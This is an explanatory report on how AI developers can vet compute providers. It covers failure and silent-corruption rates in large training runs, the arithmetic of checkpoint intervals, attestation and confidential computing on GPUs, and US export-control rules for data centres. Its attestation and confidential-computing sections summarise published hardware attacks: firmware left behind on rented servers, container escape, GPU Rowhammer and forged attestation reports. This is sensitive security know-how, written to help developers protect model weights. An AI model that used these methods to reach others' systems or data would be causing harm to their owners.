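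Several developers publish only the share of time that went into useful work. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for ByteDance's two runs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on a larger scale, across several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 98.48% "availability" on tens of thousands of accelerators. "Availability" could include hours when the cluster was running slowly, so a contract should define any percentage it guarantees.

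Excluding faulty machines when a run restarts makes failures much less frequent. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that a service that does this made the average time between failures 3.3 times longer, although NVIDIA both trained the model and sells the service. A cloud customer may be unable to do the same. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a run on 4,096 rented GPUs in which every restart brought a new, anonymised selection of servers, so the team could not keep a history of suspect ones. A developer should insist on permanent identifiers for the machines it rents.

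### Hangs, slow machines and blame

Wan and colleagues found that crashes with a clear error message took about a minute to notice and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. But about 11% of the incidents ByteDance logged over three months were hangs, slowdowns or invalid results with no clear signal. Engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand.

When a job hangs, ByteDance's software compares what every machine is executing. Healthy machines are usually all waiting at the same point, so the software finds the ones that differ and removes their whole group, typically eight machines of which one or two are faulty. This removes some good machines but lets thousands of others resume work. In one case, engineers needed several more days of testing to establish that two of the removed machines had defective GPU cores.

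Slow machines can be harder to spot because the rest of the cluster slows down with them. In the Llama 3 run, Meta found that the whole cluster ran 1 to 2% slower around midday because heat lowered the chips' speed. Testing tools can also cause slowdowns. ByteDance traced one to a diagnostic program that had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock speed, after which the chips automatically slowed down.

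It is often impossible to tell from the symptom alone whether the provider or the user is at fault. Among ByteDance's largest jobs in one month, Wan and colleagues traced 21 of 26 hangs to the infrastructure and 5 to users' code. They traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, another common error, to users' code. If a provider owes refunds for its own failures, the contract has to specify who investigates the cause and which logs both sides will accept.

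### Silent data corruption

The harm from silent data corruption depends on which part of a number is corrupted. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (a power of two) and seven hold the fraction. A fault that flips the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 to about 0.504, while one that flips the first bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38.

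A wrong number can then enter the sum that all the chips share. Every copy of the model receives the same bad update, so comparing the copies afterwards won't reveal the error. Meta (2025) describes two common outcomes. In one, the corruption produces a NaN ("not a number"), an invalid value that spreads through every later calculation until the cluster stops. In the other, the wrong values remain plausible and training appears to continue, but the model stops improving, which engineers may not notice for weeks or months.

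*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that corruption could shift a model's weights away from their correct values while the loss stayed about the same. This doesn't establish whether such a model is worse in use, but a developer that monitored only the loss would not know that anything had happened.

Developers have regularly found such corruption on large clusters. Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, or one every nine days, and in *Gemini* (2023), Google expected it to affect training every week or two. In Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to corruption or other numerical errors and traced all of them to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

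All these figures leave out undetected faults. Meta estimates that about one device in a thousand now produces silent errors, which would mean about 100 bad chips in a cluster of 100,000. If each of the seven servers had one bad GPU, only about one GPU in 4,600 would be bad. Meta may have screened out most of the other bad GPUs beforehand, or some may have gone unnoticed.

The most direct way to catch a bad chip is to give every machine the same calculation and compare the answers bit by bit. This requires deterministic software, which always adds numbers in the same order, so Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off some optimisations. A fixed calculation can still miss a chip that makes errors only on certain data, at certain temperatures or after months of wear. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's own diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that heavy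 training loads can expose defects that factory tests missed, so passing a burn-in test provides only limited reassurance.

Google also replays training steps whose results look suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google replayed about 0.25% of steps and that 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. That is about one corrupted step in 6,700, or one every day and a half if steps took 20 seconds, as they do at Meta. Google's newer Ironwood chip has circuits that test its matrix arithmetic during manufacture and burn-in.

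Protection against silent data corruption may be possible with less extra computation. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) limited the damage by recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked harmful. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors did the most lasting harm in the calculations that determine how much other tokens matter to the current one. Protecting these calculations and checking for abnormal values elsewhere slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76%. Both teams injected faults into models of roughly a billion weights or fewer, so the methods still need testing on large runs.

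A vetter should ask how often the provider tests for silent errors and whether the tests run between jobs or during them. Meta's most thorough sweep takes 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines, so a two-month run could finish before some of them were tested. A lighter test that runs alongside normal work covers all the machines in days.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes more time. John Young published a simple rule for the best interval in 1974. If each save costs C minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and the run saves every T minutes, the share of time lost is about

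C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work the run has to repeat, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM)

If a save takes one minute and failures are 3.1 hours (186 minutes) apart, as in Llama 3's training, the best interval between saves is √372, or about 19 minutes. If the failure rate per chip stays constant, quadrupling the cluster halves the best interval and doubles the share of time lost. The first three rows below assume Llama 3's failure rate, and the last uses the 18 minutes between failures that Salpekar and colleagues expect.

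| GPUs | Time between failures | Best interval, 1-minute save | Time lost | Best interval, 1-second save | Time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 32,768 | 93 minutes | 14 minutes | 15% | 1.8 minutes | 1.9% |
| 65,536 | 47 minutes | 10 minutes | 21% | 1.2 minutes | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% | 46 seconds | 4.3% |

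The time each save takes matters more than the exact interval between saves. On 16,384 GPUs, saving every 30 minutes instead of every 19 would raise the share of training time lost only from 10.4% to 11.4%, while shortening each save from a minute to a second would nearly eliminate the loss. The rule leaves out the time needed to restart, which is the same however often the run saves. On 100,000 GPUs, restarts can take more time than the losses the rule counts.

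ByteDance has nearly eliminated the delay from saving by copying the data in the background. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a conventional save stopped training for 7 to 13 seconds, while theirs stopped it for 0.04 seconds or less. Saving after every step then slowed training by less than 1%. The copies go into the memory and local disks of other machines, chosen so that removing a whole group of machines does not destroy both copies. This gives the developer more copies of the weights to protect.

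### Colossus 1

Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, shows how a cluster can suit one kind of work but not another. SpaceX had planned to train its Grok models on three campuses joined into one cluster, according to the Bloomberg article *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026). Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two, its network was ageing, and it contained several generations of NVIDIA chips, whereas the newer sites were more uniform. SpaceX decided that the facility was worth more as a rental and leased it to Anthropic. The account comes from unnamed people, and SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

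Distance alone probably did not cause the trouble. A signal takes about 80 microseconds to cross 10 miles of fibre, which is negligible if the sites exchange updates once in a 20-second step. Delays become serious if chips at different sites have to exchange many small messages within each step, or if the link cannot carry the updates fast enough. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple data centres, so network quality and how the developer divides the work seem to matter more than distance.

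The mixture of chips is a similar case. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, drawing on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, lists roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s in the cluster. If all of them share one job equally, the fast chips finish each step early and wait for the slower ones. The article blames this for a utilisation of only 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* traces the 11% figure to The Information.

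Faster chips waiting for slower ones cannot explain most of that gap. If a GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the other two types, the cluster has the capacity of 250,000 H100s. Running every chip at H100 speed would deliver 220,000, or 88% of that, which would reduce a utilisation of 40% to about 35%. The rest of the shortfall must have come from something else, such as the network, the software or idle chips, and another customer might not have the same problem.

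Tom's Hardware calls Colossus 1 Grok's original cluster and reports that its owner later moved the main training work to Colossus 2, which implies that some training happened in Memphis. Some headlines went further than the evidence, and Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, wrote that SpaceX could not make the site work for its own models. The site's 150,000 H100s alone would make a uniform cluster nine times the size of the one that trained Llama 3, if the network could support them.

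Serving a model avoids most of these difficulties because it needs only small groups of matching chips. Anthropic said it would use the capacity mainly to relieve limits on its paying users. A site's good record with customers who serve models is therefore weak evidence that it can support training.

A cluster's fitness can vary even between training runs. ByteDance's second run in the table above had nearly twice as many interruptions per chip-hour as its first, on a cluster of the same size. The second run trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token and needed more custom code. The code may not fully explain the increase, because automatic restarts that removed a suspect machine also rose, from about 43 a month to 71. An older study, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), found that training models of 7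 billion weights tended to overheat the GPUs and warmed the server room by about 5°C. Failures fell after the operators improved the cooling.

### What the records leave out

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that developers have rarely published complete logbooks of their training runs. They usually publish a table or a single percentage instead. Most published records come from companies that run their own clusters and have engineers who can change everything from the chips' settings to the training code. A developer that rents identical machines may get worse results.

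Successful runs are over-represented in published records because failed runs seldom lead to papers. The figures published since Llama 3, excluding those for new accelerators, range from about 50,000 to 130,000 chip-hours per interruption, while SemiAnalysis assumes 25,000 for a good commercial provider. Experienced operators may do that much better, but developers also have little reason to publish figures from a bad year. The problems at Colossus 1, for example, became public through anonymous sources.

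Averages can also make a cluster look more reliable than it is. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports an average of four days between failures of "core cluster hardware". It also lists 36 failures of optical network modules as 19% of the total, which implies about 190 hardware failures. At one every four days, that many failures would take about two years. The four-day average must therefore cover only some of the hardware, or only a later period with fewer failures.

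A provider's next site may differ from its last. The *Salamandra* team expected more faulty GPUs because its cluster was brand new, and the first months of the cluster in *SIGMA* had the worst rate in the table. Management can also change. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reports that a new team of rocket engineers now runs Musk's data centres and works very differently from the people who built the first ones in record time.

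A vetter should ask for raw incident logs from the provider's most similar site, including those for jobs that customers abandoned. The logs should show the chip type, firmware version and number of chip-hours behind each figure. The vetter may also want to ask which of the engineers who ran that site will work at the new one.

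## Attack experiments and hardware attestation

Records of training runs describe almost only accidents. Evidence about deliberate interference comes mainly from security researchers, who attack rented servers or chips they have bought, tell the maker what they found, and publish after it has had time to respond. Each result applies to one product at a particular date, so a vetter can use it to ask whether the provider has installed any available fix.

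### What a fellow customer can reach

A customer who rents a whole server may inherit whatever the previous customer left in its firmware. In an experiment on IBM's SoftLayer cloud, the security company Eclypsium rented a server, made a harmless change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller, returned the machine and later rented it again from a different account. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) reports that the altered firmware, the controller's logs and its main password were all still there, although IBM had removed an extra administrator account. A malicious customer could have left a program that spied on the next customer.

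IBM classed the problem as low severity, arguing that the controllers have little processing power and that it had seen no sign of exploitation, according to SC Media. Eclypsium scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, because a controller can read the server's memory and send data to an outside network. Copying a password or an encryption key takes very little processing power, so Eclypsium's score seems more accurate. IBM did start rewriting the firmware of every controller before giving a server to another customer. Eclypsium had first reported the flaw in September 2018 and still saw no change in mid-February 2019. A developer that takes over used servers should ask for evidence that the provider rewrites firmware between customers, or rewrite it itself before loading any weights.

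When several customers share a server, software has to keep them apart. Many providers use containers, packaged programs that run separately but share the machine's operating system. In May 2025 Wiz, which sells cloud-security software, reported a flaw in the NVIDIA toolkit that connects containers to GPUs. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a customer who could run a container on a shared server could take full control of the server, including every other customer's data and models. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2025). NVIDIA published a security bulletin and a corrected version in July, which each provider then had to install.

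Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before. Wiz advises providers never to rely on containers alone, but to add a stronger barrier such as virtual machines, which each have their own operating system. A developer that rents whole servers doesn't share them with other customers, so this flaw matters less for a large training run than for small serving or testing jobs. An attacker could still target the developer through a malicious container that its engineers download.

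Researchers at the University of Toronto have since attacked GPU memory using Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid, repeated access to some memory cells changes the data in neighbouring cells. In their GPUBreach experiment, a user with ordinary access to an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, gained full control of the host computer in under 20 seconds, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The team also altered one instruction in an NVIDIA software library, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to about zero with almost no change in speed. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and three large cloud companies in November 2025. Google paid them a reward, and NVIDIA indicated it might update its security guidance.

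NVIDIA's main recommended defence against Rowhammer is error-correcting memory, which repairs single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors. In *GPUThor* (2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues took over an A6000 machine with error correction switched on. They could also crash the card about once an hour, and a cloud provider can need up to 20 minutes to bring a crashed card back. They rented the other three models they tested from a provider that gave customers no option to switch error correction on. NVIDIA learned of the results in April 2026 and planned to publish a notice on 25 August.

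All these cards use GDDR6 memory. The chips in large training clusters generally use high-bandwidth memory, which Lin and colleagues did not attack. Their result is therefore a good reason to ask how a provider separates customers who share a workstation card, but it is weak evidence about a training cluster.

### How attestation works

A customer usually has to rely on the provider's claim that it has installed a fix. With attestation, the customer can get a signed statement from the hardware instead. The details differ between manufacturers, but the process generally has six steps.

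1. The manufacturer fixes a secret in each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and issues a certificate that lets anyone check its signatures.
2. At start-up, code that nobody can alter measures the next piece of firmware before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short number calculated from the whole file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Each layer then measures the one after it.
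3. The customer sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the challenge, the measurements and the firmware versions. An operator can't reuse a report from before it changed the software, because that report contains an old challenge.
5. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with those of the software it has approved.
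6. If everything matches, the customer's key server sends the key that decrypts the model, locked so that only the attested machine can open it.

The developer should make the comparison in step 5 itself, or hire someone independent to do it, because a provider that supplied the list of expected values could approve its own changes. The report describes only the software that started, so if an intruder exploits a bug in approved software a week later, the start-up measurements stay the same.

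An attestation report also does not cover every device in the server. On AMD's processors, it covers the security processor's firmware, the main processor's microcode and the customer's virtual machine, but not the management controller. AMD instead designed the system assuming that the controller and the provider's other software may be hostile. The report therefore would not reveal altered controller firmware like the kind Eclypsium left behind.

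An obvious way to cheat would be to load old firmware with a known flaw and report it as new. AMD tries to prevent this by giving each firmware version its own key, as Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain. In simplified form, if the chip's secret is s and H is a hash function, which nobody can run backwards, then the value for version v is

k(v) = H applied to s, 255 − v times

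Version 10 receives the result of 245 hashes. Hashing that result once more gives the value for version 9, but no one can reverse a hash to get the value for version 11. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore cannot sign as newer firmware. This depends on keeping s secret, since anyone who has s can calculate the key for every version.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing is meant to keep the operator out after the software has started. The main processor runs the customer's work in a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software never has. NVIDIA extended this to GPUs with its Hopper generation. The GPU starts in a protected mode, encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs, and releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The customer checks two reports, one from the GPU and one from the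 processor, because NVIDIA requires an Intel or AMD processor with its own secure mode. In *AI Security Priorities*, specialists ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the areas of AI security they considered.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows jobs down. They ran the same jobs with it on and off, using one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

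| Job | Cost of protection |
| --- | --- |
| Serving a model with 229 billion weights, 4 GPUs | 1.5% less output |
| The same model, 8 GPUs | About 3% less output |
| Serving a small model on 1 GPU with unmodified software | 34 to 39% less output |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with 43 billion weights, 8 GPUs | Steps 11% longer |
| Training a standard model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers, 8 GPUs | Steps 13% longer |
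| The same model, 8-bit numbers | Steps 24% longer |

The arithmetic inside each chip barely slows down. The slowdown comes from passing encrypted commands and data between the processor and the GPU, and from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Better software removes nearly all of the first slowdown, which explains the gap between 1.5% and 39% in serving. It cannot remove the second, which matters more in training because training moves far more data between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training slowdown as 10 to 13%, a range that excludes their own 8-bit result. They work for Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software, so they have some reason to want low figures, but they also published the high ones.

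If steps took 13% longer, a 90-day run would last almost 12 more days. On 100,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour, the extra time would cost about $84 million. A developer might well pay this to protect a model worth billions.

The slowdown is probably larger on a real cluster, because these measurements cover only one server. Normally a GPU exchanges data directly with the network card, but NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this on the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested. Data for another server therefore has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU.

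Suppose 128 GPUs hold one copy of a model with a trillion weights and share updates with the other copies through an all-reduce. At two bytes per weight, each GPU holds 15.6 gigabytes of updates and sends about 31 gigabytes per step. A network card running at 400 gigabits a second would take 0.6 seconds to send this. The encrypted path would take at least 3.1 seconds, or about 16% of the 20-second steps at Meta, which would slow training unless the software could overlap the transfer with other work. The slowdown would be greater for a model whose parts exchange data between servers many times within a step.

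Serving mostly avoids this problem, since its traffic often stays inside one server, on links that the hardware already protects.

Confidential computing also makes large training runs harder to maintain. The protected mode switches off detailed GPU profiling and some timing functions, since an operator could use them to learn secrets. Engineers looking for one slow chip among thousands would lack those tools. Every replacement server also has to pass attestation before it joins the job, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long that takes. On a cluster with a failure every 18 minutes, even short delays would add up. An outage of the developer's key server would be worse, because restarted machines could not open their checkpoints.

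NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends protection to a whole rack by encrypting all the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises nearly the speed of unprotected hardware at that scale. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still need about 1,400 such racks and protected links between them. At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, NVIDIA presented a solution for several machines working together and said that attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system is a challenge.

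A standard called TDISP should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected boundary, but Asad and Grunseid's equipment did not yet support it. Owners of current Grace Blackwell racks may get a different option, called "Confidential Bare Metal". Super Protocol (2026), a vendor in this field, lists support for it on these racks, announced on 21 October. With this option, the customer must build and secure the whole software stack, including the host's operating system, which would probably be easier for a large developer than a small one.

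### Who can still read the model

The makers of hardware protection promise less than a substitute for trusting the provider, although it is sometimes presented as one. The table shows who could read the weights, and who could stop the run, if the protection worked as its makers intend.

| Person or company | Could read the weights? | Could stop the run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another customer on shared equipment | No | Possibly |
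| Provider's administrator working remotely | No | Yes |
| Someone with physical access to the machine | Possibly, because the makers exclude some physical attacks | Yes |
| Chip maker | Yes, with malicious firmware or a certificate for a fake chip | Possibly |
| Developer's own staff with the right access | Yes | Yes |

The protection does not change the last column. A provider can still switch off an attested cluster during a payment dispute, or give the machines to someone else when the contract ends. Only the contract and spare capacity elsewhere help with these risks.

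Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested the third row in *TEE.fail*. They built the necessary equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, which earlier work had estimated would cost about $170,000. With it they extracted a signing key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign a report for any software on any machine. They also ran GPU work without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

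The researchers passed the GPU check with a genuine report from a different computer. A fresh challenge cannot prevent this, because the other computer's GPU can produce a valid response. Only the processor's report ties the GPU to the machine doing the work, so a forged processor report undermines both checks. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers calling the protected virtual machine the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's system.

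Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD, whose processors the researchers also attacked, takes the same position and plans no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A firmware update could not fix the underlying weakness, which is that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing this requires a new encryption engine in the processor, and calls waiting for one unrealistic.

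This is a problem for a developer that worries about the provider itself, for instance because the provider builds rival models. The hardware is supposed to keep out the same people who run the data center. A single stolen signing key would let the provider present an unprotected machine as a protected one, without tampering with thousands of servers. The developer's key server would then send that machine the key that decrypts the model.

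The protection still makes an attack considerably harder. A remote intruder or a single dishonest administrator would need physical access to a server, where they may be caught by guards or on camera. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept reports only from specific processors known to be in secure places. A developer could record the identity of every processor during its site inspection and set its key server to refuse all others. The list alone would not help if someone later stole a key from a listed processor, so the developer would also want its own guards or seals on the racks.

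Shen and Qin's experiment is more damaging to the claim that only the chip maker and people with physical access need to be trusted. They gave their attacker the powers of a provider's administrator, who controls the server's software and can rewrite its firmware remotely. On AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with AMD's current form of protection, they recovered the chip's secret using software alone. That gave them the key for every firmware version, so they could forge a report showing the latest version.

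AMD responded in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack begins with a flaw that it had already disclosed. In May it published a security notice about that first stage. The response does little to protect customers, because a forged report has a valid signature and the newest version number. A developer can protect itself by refusing Milan processors. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their work is not evidence that newer generations have the same fault.

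Customers also have limited means of checking the GPU half of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, found that most of the design's components are closed and many technical details are undefined. The researchers had to piece the design together from experiments and scattered public sources. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee held and measured only its overhead. A developer that uses this protection therefore relies heavily on NVIDIA's own engineering and testing.

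### Data centres that can prove what they run

Existing attestation covers individual chips and machines. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), by IAPS researcher Onni Aarne, proposes extending it to the whole building. The system would combine signed reports from processors, GPUs and network chips with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable records of who entered. Outsiders could then check at any moment how the data centre is configured and what it is running, instead of relying on an earlier audit.

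The cameras address the weakness that Chuang and colleagues exploited, because they would record an attack that requires opening a server. An auditor might also be able to confirm the general design of a model without seeing its weights. Aarne acknowledges that the technology exists only as a patchwork and that nobody can write it into a law or agreement until precise standards exist. Someone would also have to watch the recordings or test software that does, and a provider's technicians open servers for good reasons every day.

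*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, which could produce verifiable statements about how the chip has been used. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs would be good enough for governments that distrust each other, because manufacturers design them for lower stakes and hurry them to market, and most buyers cannot judge their security. They prefer open designs that experts from several countries have reviewed. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed.

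Inspectors would also take finished devices at random and test them to destruction if necessary. If they test a share p of all devices, and an attacker has tampered with n of them, the chance that they pick at least one of those is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the inspectors test one device in a thousand, their chance of picking at least one altered device is 63% if the attacker altered 1,000, 1% if the attacker altered ten, and 0.1% if the attacker altered one. Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a large model would require many compromised chips, while extracting a finished model might require just one. Random testing is therefore much better suited to enforcing an agreement on large training runs than to preventing model theft.

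A developer negotiating for a cluster today can get some of this without waiting for new chips. It can require signed firmware reports from every server that supports them, check the reports with its own software, and match each chip's identity to its position in the racks. It can also ask for camera recordings to be stored where the provider cannot edit them. For training across many servers, it should ask the provider to demonstrate the protected mode on the developer's training code at a useful scale, because published speeds for serving are weak evidence of how such training will perform.

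## How governments vet compute providers

A government can stop a data centre from getting chips, which gives it more power over a compute provider than most customers have. The United States has used this power since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Because these controls apply to chips that go abroad, chips for a site like the one in Texas where Anthropic will rent from Lambda don't need a BIS licence.

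### Approving a foreign data centre in advance

Exporters normally apply for a licence for each sale. In October 2024 BIS offered data centres a faster route, as "validated end users". Officials would examine the operator once, and suppliers could then ship it chips without separate licences. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) gives the decision to a committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

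An applicant had to disclose much of what a private vetter would want to know. It had to list its current and potential customers, any ties to organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists, its network design and its service providers. It also had to explain who could enter each building or log in to its systems, how it would record and investigate incidents, and how much compute each use needed. Its government had to give the United States assurances about safe use, and the applicant had to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

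Approval allowed a company to receive certain chips at certain addresses. The company then had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them and who its customers were. BIS could change, suspend or revoke the approval. The company did not have to show that its cluster could sustain a training run. BIS expected only about ten applications.

### Security conditions that never took effect

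In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies, and extended export control to the weights of the most advanced closed models. It also split the data-centre scheme in two. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could get one approval for sites in most of the world, while others needed approval country by country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the split accounted for arrangements where different companies own the building, guard it, own the machines, run the machines' security and use the compute.

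The rule set out the most detailed conditions that any government has published for data centres holding frontier models. In the table, "restricted countries" means China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo.

| Subject | Condition for approval |
| --- | --- |
| Ownership | No control or influence from restricted countries; disclosure of all but very small stakes held from there; sound finances |
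| Equipment | No dependence on advanced chips or network equipment made by companies from restricted countries |
| Building | No windows in the server area; patrols at all hours, or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | Checks on everyone with unescorted access; nobody who has worked for a restricted country's government, military or intelligence service |
| General security | The controls in FedRAMP's high list and nine more, which an accredited assessor confirms every year |
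| Weights | Storage on devices that no other organisation uses; limits on outgoing data |
| Reports | A count of chips at each site twice a year, including those lost, broken, moved or resold |

The nine additional controls include test break-ins at the building, a staffed security operations centre, and security rules for contractors' employees. Ordinary audits often leave out all three.

Under the condition on outgoing data, if an interface was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined set of requests. For a 2-terabyte model, that means any interface faster than about 1 megabit per second. Most commercial services are faster than this, but they already accept only narrow requests. The condition would have mattered more for maintenance and management links, through which an administrator can normally send anything.

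An approved company also needed permission to train a controlled model, even in part, outside the United States and its 18 allies. It could fine-tune such a model there using no more than 25% of the operations in the original training. As reinforcement learning takes a growing share of compute, more of the later training would have exceeded that limit.

The rule controlled a model's weights only if training had used at least 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, so the rule would not have controlled their weights.

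No data centre ever had to meet these conditions. Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, and with the main security and staffing conditions from January 2026. But on 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objects to the burden on American companies and to the demotion of dozens of countries to "second-tier status", but does not criticise the security conditions. A developer could still copy these conditions into a contract, since the underlying NIST controls are public.

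### What applies now

The older licence requirements for chips stayed in force after May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule and its control on weights, and ended the data-centre scheme begun in 2024, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

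The new rule is mainly about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad because they cannot import them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in restricted countries or owned by parent companies there. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, or 2% of 10^26, so the rule covers customers far smaller than frontier developers.

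The rule requires suppliers to find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. It also explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later begins to serve restricted customers. The limit applies to the total capacity of linked sites, so a data centre cannot avoid it by splitting capacity among them.

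Officials decide licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though recipients with US headquarters are exempt if they report every month. The US Bureau of Industry and Security is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

For a developer worried about theft of its weights, BIS's current vetting is narrower than the Diffusion Rule promised. BIS examines whether a Chinese company could use the data centre, but the general rule doesn't require guards, encryption or limits on outgoing data. A data centre with no Chinese customers could satisfy the rule and still be easy for Chinese hackers to steal from. BIS can attach security conditions to individual licences, but it rarely publishes them.

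### Stargate UAE

The public may learn little about such conditions, as Stargate UAE shows. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building this one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, NVIDIA and SoftBank, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of chips equivalent to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. At an assumed two kilowatts per GPU, these would use about 70 megawatts, or about 140 if each processor counts as two GPUs. The approval therefore covered only a small part of the planned cluster, similar to an early stage in the staged certification of a site.

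In vetting G42's ownership, US officials have worried mostly about China. G42 promised to divest from Huawei before its partnership with Microsoft, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. The ownership test in the Diffusion Rule also focused on China. A developer should also consider what the UAE government could do, since its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs G42, which would hold the weights.

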